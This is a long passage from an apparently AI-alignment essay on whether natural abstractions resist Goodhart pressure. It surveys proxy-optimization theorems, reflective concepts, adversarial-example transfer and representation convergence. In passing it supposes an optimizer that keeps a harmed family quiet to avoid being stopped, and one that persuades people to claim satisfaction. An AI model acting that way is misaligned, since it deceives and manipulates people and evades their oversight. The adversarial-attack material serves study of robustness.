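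Sampling preserves the theorems' guarantees as long as the samples are ordinary. A single draw is the case N = 1, where the ceiling on the error is ε. But people want AI to do things that rarely or never happen by themselves. If a fraction p of ordinary plans would achieve a goal, restricting the draw to those plans makes each of them 1/p times as likely, and the ceiling rises to ε/p. With the coin example's ε of 0.058 bits, the guarantee for a yes-or-no latent rules out nothing once fewer than about one in 17 ordinary plans would achieve the goal.

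## Can a natural concept leave out what people value?

If a machine reads a natural concept perfectly and the world stays in ordinary conditions, an optimizer has no false readings or rare states to exploit. But the concept can still leave out things people value. A natural latent contains only the information that separate parts of the world share, so it omits anything recorded in only one part, and people sometimes care about that information.

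### One household in a thousand

The following example does not come from a published source. A town has 1,000 households, whose incomes vary around a common level with a standard deviation of 10. If we know the level, learning one household's income doesn't help us predict any other's. If we divide the town into two halves of 500, we can estimate the level from the average income in either half to within about 10/√500, or 0.45. The level, which we can call "prosperity", is an approximate natural latent because we can estimate it closely from either half and it accounts for everything the two halves have in common.

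One household then loses 50. This is a disaster for the family, but the average in their half of the town falls by only 50/500 = 0.1, well within the sampling error of 0.45. The average in the other half doesn't change, so prosperity doesn't reflect the loss.

A machine that maximizes prosperity might even cause such a loss. Suppose it measures the average income of the whole town exactly, and a new road would cost one household 50 while earning each of the other 999 households 0.06. The others gain about 60 in total, so the average rises and the machine builds the road. Some people would accept that trade, but many would think ruining one family matters more than giving everyone else a few pennies. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the machine already measures prosperity correctly.

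A designer might add the spread of incomes to the target, since it can also be estimated from either half. But the loss raises the variance in one half only from about 100 to 105, which is less than the sampling error of about 6. The loss would be obvious from the lowest income in town, but that household lives in only one half, so its income is not part of the natural latent. If 100 households scattered across the town had each lost 50, the losses would be detectable in both halves, and poverty would be a natural concept.

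Abstractions are useful because they discard details that make almost no difference elsewhere. The concept of prosperity omits the household for the same reason that the concept of a tree omits the positions of its molecules. But many people would care about the family, whereas nobody misses the molecules.

### What happens to whatever a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. A machine maximizes a continuous proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The paper proves that if the world settles into a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every omitted attribute is at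 its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the proxy is at its highest value while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources toward them, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so anyone who watched only the early stages would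 conclude that the proxy was working. The total then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum isn't always harmful, so showing that people end up worse off requires a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness, which roughly means that if any attribute keeps changing in one direction, the state eventually becomes either infeasible or worse than any chosen standard. They prove that, under this condition, optimization does at least any given amount of damage if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

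Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall very far. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. Total value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), total value rises from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty falls to zero. Compactness holds in both cases. It is too strong because it rules out every measure of value that has a lower limit, although a proxy can fail even when such a limit exists.

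Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best possible state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the machine had done nothing. In the example, both conditions hold for a world that starts at (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds for one that starts at (2, 2).

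Actual Balance is plausible for most things that people value. It also tempts designers to measure only half of the town, since either half reveals the town's prosperity. If they measure only the northern half, every income in the south is an omitted attribute, and a machine that can move money north will keep doing so until the south has nothing left.

The theorem assumes that the machine can lower any attribute without lowering the others, and that doing so frees resources. The first assumption fails for the patches of a rotating gear. Nobody can slow one patch while the rest keep turning, so an omitted patch is safe. But one household's income can fall while others rise. Mediation suggests that the details a natural latent omits are usually more like incomes, because under ordinary conditions the details of one half aren't tied to those of the other. Even then, the machine gains nothing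 by changing a detail unless the change frees something useful.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

If the machine averages all 1,000 incomes, its proxy omits no household, so the theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by considering proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Fully optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another. If the possible attribute values are bounded and people would value some state on the frontier at only η, then fully optimizing some proxy of this kind brings the true value down to η or below.

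In one example, an AI that runs a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective trades one for the other at the wrong rate, the AI may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Average income has the same weakness. It counts every household, but a loss of 50 to one household lowers it as much as a loss of 0.05 to each of 1,000 households.

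Cross and colleagues also prove a more alarming theorem about proxies tested on sampled states of a continuous, bounded world. Suppose designers accept a proxy if it is rarely wrong by more than some tolerance. However strict the test, some proxy will pass it but give its highest score to the worst possible state. The proof builds this proxy from the true values by adding a spike at the worst state, along with some smaller adjustments. The spike is so narrow that the test will almost certainly miss it.

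The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues remark that their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. They use "natural" informally, but the remark supports part of the case for natural abstractions, because a concept shared by many learners should lack quirks like a narrow spike at one point. A wrong tradeoff between attributes is much harder to rule out this way. If a and b are two attributes, the formula a + 2b is no more peculiar than 2a + b, and a machine could learn both attributes perfectly without learning which formula people prefer.

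### Are the things people care about natural?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth bases his case for optimism on what people care about. He says that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If people mostly care about everyday things like these, a designer need not consider every way of valuing every arrangement of particles. Wentworth also argues that anyone who wants to influence distant things has to work through natural abstractions, because noise wipes out all other information on the way.

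This claim is about the things people value, such as trees and friends. It doesn't follow that human values themselves are natural, and Wentworth has said he is agnostic about that. The distinction matters because knowing exactly what a tree is doesn't settle how many trees to cut down to build a hospital.

Wentworth also has a good reply to the household example, which is that abstractions can be local. In the interview, he and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss a house with a directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons*. The episode is a natural abstraction only within the cone of air that carries the signal. Similarly, the family's hardship is a natural latent across the parts of their own life, because their bank balance, unpaid bills and empty refrigerator all reveal it, but not across the two halves of the town. On this view, the designer chose a concept at the wrong scale.

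The reply seems right but incomplete. A machine could represent the family's situation using concepts as natural as prosperity, and a designer could give it 1,000 local concepts instead of a single one for the whole town. But the machine would still need weights for comparing each family's hardship with the other families' gains, and facts about each household don't provide them. Cross and colleagues show that getting these weights wrong can be as harmful as leaving a family out.

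Similar problems would affect attempts to limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can safely maximize a suitable proxy if it keeps every omitted attribute constant. They acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is large and unknown. Wentworth suggests measuring a machine's impact by its effect on high-level abstractions, since nobody minds if it disturbs a few air molecules. That would shorten the list, but a measure based on the whole town's abstractions would ignore the ruined family along with the molecules.

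### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

In his reply to Wentworth in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky calls human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) "heavily reflective concepts". A concept is reflective if its boundary depends on how the mind using it works. His example is "easy to understand". People treat easiness as a property of a book or a proof, but it partly describes the effort their own brains make. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, and what people mean by "easy" might not match any combination of those categories.

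Another participant proposed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Someone else objected that even marriage depends on the speaker, since a Catholic priest may say that a couple with an annulment never married, while other people say they did. Human values seem more reflective than any of these, because much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as happiness and pain, or control over their own futures. A robot that only minimizes the amount of blue in the world has a much less reflective goal.

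One commenter replied that anyone can restate a reflective concept as a fact about the person who uses it. "Easy for Maria to understand" describes Maria, and an observer can learn it by watching what she struggles with. The commenter thought people could learn what an intelligent alien species finds easy, or considers ethical, without sharing its way of thinking. Another commenter, like Wentworth, expected a system that predicts people well to represent their values. Someone who wants to predict students' mistakes on a math problem benefits from knowing the right answer, even if most students never find it.

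These replies show that an AI could learn reflective concepts, but they don't show that the concepts would hold up under optimization. An AI can check its concept of an apple against new apples, but it can check its concept of what people would accept only against people, and a powerful optimizer may create situations that nobody has judged. As one participant pointed out, an AI with alien concepts could still predict the reactions of a human overseer who is present. When no overseer is there, it has to rely on its own idea of what a person would accept, and nobody can object if that idea is subtly wrong.

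### More than one concept of value

*Alignment By Default* concedes that readers of earlier essays on the complexity of human values will probably doubt at once that values are natural. Even if those readers are wrong and the AI does have a concept of human values, it will also have concepts of what various groups of people *say* about values. Designers mostly teach an AI what people want from things people have said, so one of these other concepts will probably fit the training data better. Wentworth accepted this argument when a critic made it, and it is the main reason he thought the second stage of his plan had only a 10–20% chance of working.

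Redundancy makes a natural concept more likely to leave out what people value. Millions of documents record what people say about their values, so a learner can pick up the concept of stated values from almost any large sample of text. A value that someone has never expressed may exist only in that person's head. If training favors the more redundant concept, it will favor stated values. An optimizer aimed at stated values can succeed by persuading people to say that they are satisfied.

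Even the word "good" may point to the wrong concept. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) argues that what people mean by "goodness" doesn't match human values. Wentworth adds that defining one as the other wouldn't remove the mismatch, because words get their meaning from how people use them.

Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short essays, objected more broadly that there are too many natural abstractions. People describe one another in many ways, and several of the resulting concepts are called "human values". If none of them is natural, the hope fails, but if one is, most of the others probably are too. They may even form a continuum, which would contradict Wentworth's view that natural abstractions are discrete. Designers would then need carefully chosen examples to pick out the right concept, because the structure of the world would greatly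 narrow the candidates but not reduce them to one.

A reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, argues that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more efficient learners favor it and if it is easier to find inside the models they build. On this view, an AI would mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster. For values, the essay's guess is that this concept is a minimal summary of "ideal values", the ones that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue.

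A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to pursue. Another reply described the minimal summary as what the different models of human values have in common, and suggested that it would be safe to optimize. The theorem about omitted attributes gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose one person values health and beauty, another values health and freedom, and a third values health and friendship, so that they have only health in common. A machine that maximizes health, and can trade beauty, freedom and friendship for it, will reduce those three to their minimum. All three people might be worse off, even though they all value health.

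### Does caring about something make it natural?

The best answer to this objection is that the things people care about usually affect more than one place. A family that loses its income tells friends, applies for help and stops buying things at local shops, which spreads information about the loss through the town. Suppose each of the 500 households in the other half of the town has an independent 2% chance of hearing about it. On average ten of them would hear, and the chance that none would is only about one in 24,000. Anyone who questioned every household in either half would almost certainly find out.

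The loss is now redundant information. A natural latent is the largest redundant latent, so any natural latent across the two halves must now include the loss, and prosperity alone no longer qualifies. An AI that learned everything the two halves have in common would know about the family. But a designer who had already chosen average income as the target would get the same road as before, because nobody added the gossip to the target.

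*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the concepts a learner forms depend on its goals. It describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a player can change the color of any square. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. According to the essay, the first player will learn the concept "top half" and the second will learn "middle", even if they have the same senses and memory. If so, an AI with goals different from ours might not need our concepts. Wentworth replied that learners converge on the same concepts only if their goals require general-purpose abilities, and the goals in this game don't.

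A small extension of the game, not in the essay, supports the argument that caring spreads information. Suppose the grid starts with random colors, and an observer doesn't know which player will use it. At first, the squares on the left give no information about those on the right. Once a player has finished, 18 of the 36 squares, nine in each half, have a color that only that player would have chosen, so either half reveals the player's goal. The goal also determines every square, so by acting on the goal, the player has made it an exact natural latent.

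The extension also shows that actions reveal people's values only in situations they have faced. Two players who agree about all 36 squares would leave identical grids, even if they would disagree about a 37th. A strong optimizer may create situations that people have not faced.

Many people can know about something without knowing its details. Suppose a family owns the only copy of a letter from a dead relative. The whole town may know that the letter exists and that the family treasures it, but only the family knows its contents. If a machine replaced the letter with a forgery, every record elsewhere in the town would still be accurate.

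Some losses never become widely known. A family may hide its poverty out of shame, and infants, animals and people not yet born can't tell anyone what they have lost. News also takes time to spread, so a fast machine may finish its work first. If complaints would lead people to stop the road, a machine that maximizes prosperity has a reason to keep the family quiet.

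## Are the features that different networks share the robust ones?

Agreement among learners, like redundancy, is a reason to expect a natural abstraction to resist Goodhart pressure. Keeping only the features that many networks share should remove mistakes that only one network makes. A designer could therefore train many networks and prefer the features that recur, without knowing what those features mean. This argument depends on the networks making different mistakes.

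### What independent mistakes would buy

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, imagined two models, one right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, whose errors are independent. If both answer a million yes-or-no questions, the weaker model is wrong on 10,000, the stronger on 1,000, and both on only about 10. They disagree on about 10,980, and the weaker model is wrong on 9,990 of those, or about 10 out of every 11.

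Maxwell used this to argue that any classifier that makes errors is open to attack, because someone with a better model can search for inputs on which the two disagree and will usually find a mistake in the weaker one. A commenter objected that an attacker couldn't reach some mistakes by slightly altering an ordinary photograph. For example, a cat detector might mistake close-ups of the sun for cats, but no slight alteration would produce such a picture. Maxwell replied that any input chosen on purpose to fool a classifier should count as an attack. This broader definition seems better for Goodhart pressure, since an optimizer maximizing a "cat" score doesn't have to start from an ordinary photograph.

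The same numbers show why agreement looks so attractive. When the two models agree, they are wrong only about once in 100,000 questions, whereas the stronger model alone is wrong once in 1,000. But this advantage disappears quickly if the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Both wrong, per million questions | Disagreements in which the weaker model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 91% |
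| Correlation of 0.1 | 325 | 93% |
| Weaker model shares every error of the stronger | 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes shared errors about 32 times as common. The disagreements look almost the same as before, so studying them would give little warning of the increase.

Networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors, even if they start from different random weights, because they learn from the same wrong labels and accidental patterns. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, then grass helps every network recognize cows, and all of them may mistake an empty field for a picture of a cow.

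### Predictive patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Adversarial examples often *transfer*, which means an image altered to fool one network also fools others that were trained separately. Many researchers used to think of adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in a limited training set or by the geometry of images with thousands of pixels. The convergence argument ought to work fairly well if the flaws came from chance alone, but transfer suggests that separately trained networks share some of them.

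Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature on image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

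To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. They picked a new class for each training image, altered the image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. For example, a picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog to people. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

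| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned to recognize real cats by training on pictures in which no person could see a cat, so the tiny alterations to those pictures must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

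The fixed rule is the stricter test because, with random labels, an alteration might strengthen visible features just enough for a network to learn from them. If the fixed rule labels every dog "cat", a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats and do badly on real photographs. The network trained under this rule did much better than guessing on real photographs, even though the visible features predicted its training labels well. In a later reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) added that these networks had learned the invisible patterns better than the visible ones.

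Another critic suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it couldn't be copying weights, because the experiment also worked with networks of different designs. They agreed that it could be copying features, but argued that those features must be useful on real photographs, because otherwise the new network would have failed the test.

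This also suggested why adversarial examples made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made using a ResNet-50 network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Adversarial examples apparently transfer between networks to the extent that the networks use the same fragile patterns.

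Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed how such a pattern can arise even in a very simple model. Many weak signals that are nearly useless alone can add up to one useful feature, and an attacker can reverse it by pushing every signal slightly. (Goh also found that mixing a good feature with a useless, fragile one yields something that fits the formal definition, though the fixed-rule experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation.)

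A made-up example connects Goh's point with natural latents. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.03 times the label, which is +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the pixels matches it 99.9% of the time. The sum over either half of the image is right about 98% of the time, and once the label is known, one half provides no information about the other. The label is therefore an approximate natural latent, and any competent learner would discover the sum. Yet an attacker can easily reverse this redundant, widely shared feature. Moving every pixel by 0.06 against the label, a small fraction of the noise, makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time.

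### Which mistakes does agreement remove?

Some adversarial examples don't depend on a shared pattern. Preetum Nakkiran responded to the 2019 paper by constructing adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these examples learned nothing useful about real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

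In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is, calling the model-specific kind "adversarial bugs". They attacked one network, then scored how much the altered image changed the average output of four others that differed from the first only in their random starting point. The score is near 0 if the other networks barely reacted and 1 if they reacted as they would to a real image of the other class.

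When the attack could change each color value by at most 1 step out of 255, about 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored below 0.1. That share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 steps, and 0.2% at 8 steps, the usual size in robustness tests. So the smallest successful attacks mostly exploit one network's own flaws, while larger ones exploit patterns that all the networks use. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns shape a network most during training, and that an attack guided by the network's gradients therefore tends to find them.

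Bugs are also easier to get rid of. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and color changes to adversarial examples built not to transfer, the network returned to the correct class about 86% of the time, but with ordinary adversarial examples it kept the wrong class about 95% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors networks whose error stays low when their weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs among the smallest attacks from 64% to 28%. But the average change needed to exploit a shared pattern stayed at about 3 steps, while adversarial training raised it to about 13.

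The convergence argument is therefore partly right. Comparing networks should expose many model-specific mistakes, and a feature found in only one network may have those mistakes as well as the shared ones. But once an attack is large enough to use the shared patterns, comparing the network with another of the same kind offers hardly any protection. Crawford and colleagues also replicated the relabeling experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule.

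### Do other training methods use the same patterns?

A defender of natural abstractions can object that the networks in these experiments were too similar to each other, and that people evidently don't use these fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues remarked that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. That may be true of a classifier, whose only task is to predict labels, but a learner with a different task might not need the fragile patterns.

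Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They used the 2019 method to make one set of images containing mostly the robust features of an image classifier and another containing mostly non-robust ones. Then they trained networks on each set in four ways. One was the usual method of learning to predict labels, and the other three used no labels and trained networks by matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, or removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained in the same way on the original images.

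On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method. The non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method, and guessing would account for at least 10%. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. When the network learned from labels, robust features kept 88% of the original accuracy and non-robust features kept 65%. When it learned to match altered pictures, robust features kept 78% and non-robust features only 7%.

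Adversarial examples also transferred well among three network architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. On this evidence, these features are much less natural than they looked in 2019, and a designer who wants to screen out fragile features should vary the training method before the architecture.

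But networks trained on features that passed that screen were not necessarily robust. Li and colleagues also trained networks on images containing only robust features, without any adversarial training, and attacked those networks with changes of up to 4 steps. Robust accuracy was about 3.5% for the network that learned from labels and 0.2% for the one that learned to match altered pictures. Crawford and colleagues found a similar result at 8 steps. A classifier trained on "robust" images had a robust accuracy of 2%, against 62% for one that had gone through adversarial training. They found that the first classifier was again relying on non-robust patterns. The images contained the features people use, but training on them did not force a new network to use those features in a robust way.

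### Robust networks are more alike inside

Some researchers have also asked whether robust networks share more features. In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes networks so similar that "if you've trained one you've trained them all".

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested the idea on three sets of photographs in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). To see which parts of an image a network uses, they started with an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's internal activations closely matched its activations for a target picture. The result still looked like the starting picture when the network was an ordinary one, but parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish, appeared when the network was robust. They then showed these constructed pictures to other networks. On all three sets, the more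 robust the networks were, the more similarly they responded.

On ordinary photographs, however, robust networks agreed with each other about the class less often than ordinary networks did, and far less often than was possible given their accuracies. Their internal activations grew more alike on the full ImageNet collection, but not consistently on the two smaller sets.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the activations into a class. When they replaced that layer in every robust network with a new one trained in the same way, most pairs agreed more often than pairs of the original robust networks or of ordinary networks had. The new versions were somewhat less accurate and less robust, though. Two networks can apparently have nearly the same features and still use them differently, so sharing features may not be enough to make networks reach the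 same judgments.

These results make it more plausible that robust features are shared, but they don't show that shared features are robust, because the researchers made the networks robust first and measured similarity afterward.

### When an attack on one network works on another

Networks with different internal activations can make identical mistakes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into a list of activations φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w to get the output w · φ(x). The second applies an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to the same activations, and its weights undo the change. Every input that fools the first network also fools the second, because their outputs are always the same.

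Now suppose an attacker changes the activations instead of the input. The change that most harms the first network usually points in an irrelevant direction in the second. If the transformation is a random rotation and there are H activations, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. With 512 activations, that is about 3.5%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

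Gupta and colleagues found much the same with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were designed for, but attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer, except for some at the first layer. Language models showed a similar contrast, with attacks on activations transferring only between models whose internal geometry was closely aligned.

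Someone testing convergence might find low similarity between two networks' activations and conclude that the networks make independent mistakes, when in fact they share every one. An optimizer usually works through the input, as in the experiment that used probes as rewards for Gemma, and for that kind of optimizer, shared mistakes about inputs are what matter.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared how often attacks transfer among ordinary classifiers and among adversarially trained ones. They used four classifier designs, a basic attack of up to 4 steps, and only images that every classifier got right before the attack. Attacks designed for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time on average. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, the average was 5.8%.

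The difference is larger than it looks, because robust classifiers are harder to fool even with direct attacks. Direct attacks on the four robust classifiers succeeded between 14% and 42% of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target gives an average of about 18% for robust classifiers. Direct attacks of this size fool ordinary classifiers nearly every time, so their average stays near 3%. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each classifier was most sensitive to. The maps of robust classifiers overlapped and concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common.

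Wang and colleagues conclude that making systems robust in similar ways gives them similar remaining weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest one reason, which is that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making shared patterns harder to exploit. But 18% is far from 100%, so robust classifiers of different designs still make many mistakes that they don't share.

Programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it did much worse. An attack designed for one such program succeeded 80% of the time on average against eight others and the classifier alone. The systems all used the same classifier, which probably explains part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because attacks designed for a simple blurring filter succeeded only about 7% of the time against one of the more sophisticated programs.

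The low figure for ordinary classifiers seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who attributed transfer to fragile patterns that ordinary networks share. Attack size can't be the only difference, because most successful attacks in Crawford and colleagues' experiments already relied on shared patterns at 5 steps. Crawford and colleagues also used networks that all had the same design, while Wang and colleagues used different designs. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than between families. But sharing a design isn't enough for attacks to transfer. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 against a robust ResNet-50, only 0.4% worked.

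How often an attack transfers to other networks also depends on how the attack works. A basic attack takes whatever route most easily fools its own target, whether or not other networks share that flaw. Wang and colleagues also tried OPS, an attack designed to transfer. At 4 steps, it fooled the other ordinary classifiers 14% of the time. At 16 steps, it made them output one particular wrong class 12% of the time, while the basic attack never did. General damage to the image would rarely produce one chosen class out of ImageNet's 1,000, so ordinary classifiers of different designs share some weaknesses.

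The relabeling experiment can also succeed when adversarial examples rarely transfer between networks. The new network is trained on tens of thousands of altered images, so it can learn a pattern that is faint in each one. To fool an existing network, the pattern must be strong enough in a single image to outweigh everything else in that image. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence that networks share fragile patterns, but it doesn't reliably show how often adversarial examples transfer.

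### Agreement caused by the world or by similar training

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, treats agreement between learners as weak evidence, by itself, that a concept reflects the structure of the world. Learners may agree because the concept summarizes the world well, or merely because they had similar training.

The essay predicts that learners will share more concepts when they have more in common. Aliens who live under the same physics should discover arithmetic and geometry. If they are also about our size and act in similar surroundings, they should have concepts like "container" and "obstacle". We should expect them to have "money" and "promise" only if they study Earth or learn from human data. When a concept depends on more shared conditions, there are more ways for learners to differ on it.

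Its main example of a concept that depends on a network's design is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier, whose robustness mostly disappeared under stronger attacks. The experiments on training methods are better evidence for the same idea. Fragile patterns remained useful when researchers changed the random starting point or the design, but lost most of their usefulness when the training method changed. The protection that agreement gives seems to depend on how different the learners are.

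One commenter replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis was always about the pressures nearly all learners face to predict well and use little time and memory. If learners must share more than those pressures to agree, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. The commenter guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the human concept of "good". The essay raises the worry that an AI trained on human text might agree with people about goodness in nearly every ordinary case, because it learned from them, but that its concept might still diverge from theirs under strong optimization.

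Even learners under the same pressures may not find the same concepts. In *Take 5*, another essay in the Advent calendar series, Steiner argues that networks are "lazy". Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training does little to produce one. Which solution it learns first can depend on its random starting point. Networks and people may therefore both miss many concepts that would be useful to them. Steiner adds that some laziness may be desirable, because a more thorough search might reach strange solutions that nobody wants.

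If networks stop learning once they find a solution that works, the convergence argument can weaken in two ways. They may stop at different solutions, in which case a natural concept may be missing from most of them, and a designer who keeps only shared features will discard it. Or they may all stop at the same easy shortcut, which the designer will then keep. The fixed-rule experiment looks like the second case, because the networks learned the fragile patterns even though visible features also predicted the labels.

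A reply to Steiner proposed narrowing the definition of natural abstractions to those that systems shaped by local selection tend to reach. Local selection improves a system in small steps, as evolution and network training do. This answers the objection about missed concepts, because a concept that local selection can't reach no longer counts as natural. But ordinary training reaches the non-robust patterns easily, so the definition excludes them only if the systems it covers include people, or learners as different as those that Li and colleagues compared.

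Steiner suggests, among other remedies, putting information about people into the learning process itself, so that the network learns the concepts people want it to. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that image classifiers will need human assumptions built into their training if they are to be robust and understandable. Adversarial training already does this in a small way, because someone has to decide which changes to a picture shouldn't matter. Steiner points out that building in human assumptions gives up on neutrality and on much of the original hope that the right concepts would emerge without anyone specifying them.

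## Do larger and more similar models become harder to fool?

Agreement between learners should protect more against Goodhart pressure when the learners have less in common, and a network trained only on pictures shares very little with one trained only on text. If even these two come to represent the world in the same way as they grow, natural concepts might emerge from scale alone. That would help only if larger models that are more similar to each other are also harder to fool.

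### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; pictures and captions correspond to the shadows.

The main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. A network turns each item into a list of activations, and two items are neighbors if their activations are similar. Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model, then calculated what share of the two lists matched. With ten neighbors and 1,024 picture-caption pairs, two unrelated models would score about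 0.01, and models with identical lists would score 1.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Vision and language models also became steadily more alike as the language models got better at predicting text. But their similarity score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbors matched. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

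They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealized world in which every picture or sentence is a complete record of some event. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. In the idealized world, the best such network satisfies

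similarity of a and b = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The right-hand side is the same whether the events reach the network as pictures or as words, so both kinds of network should learn the same similarities.

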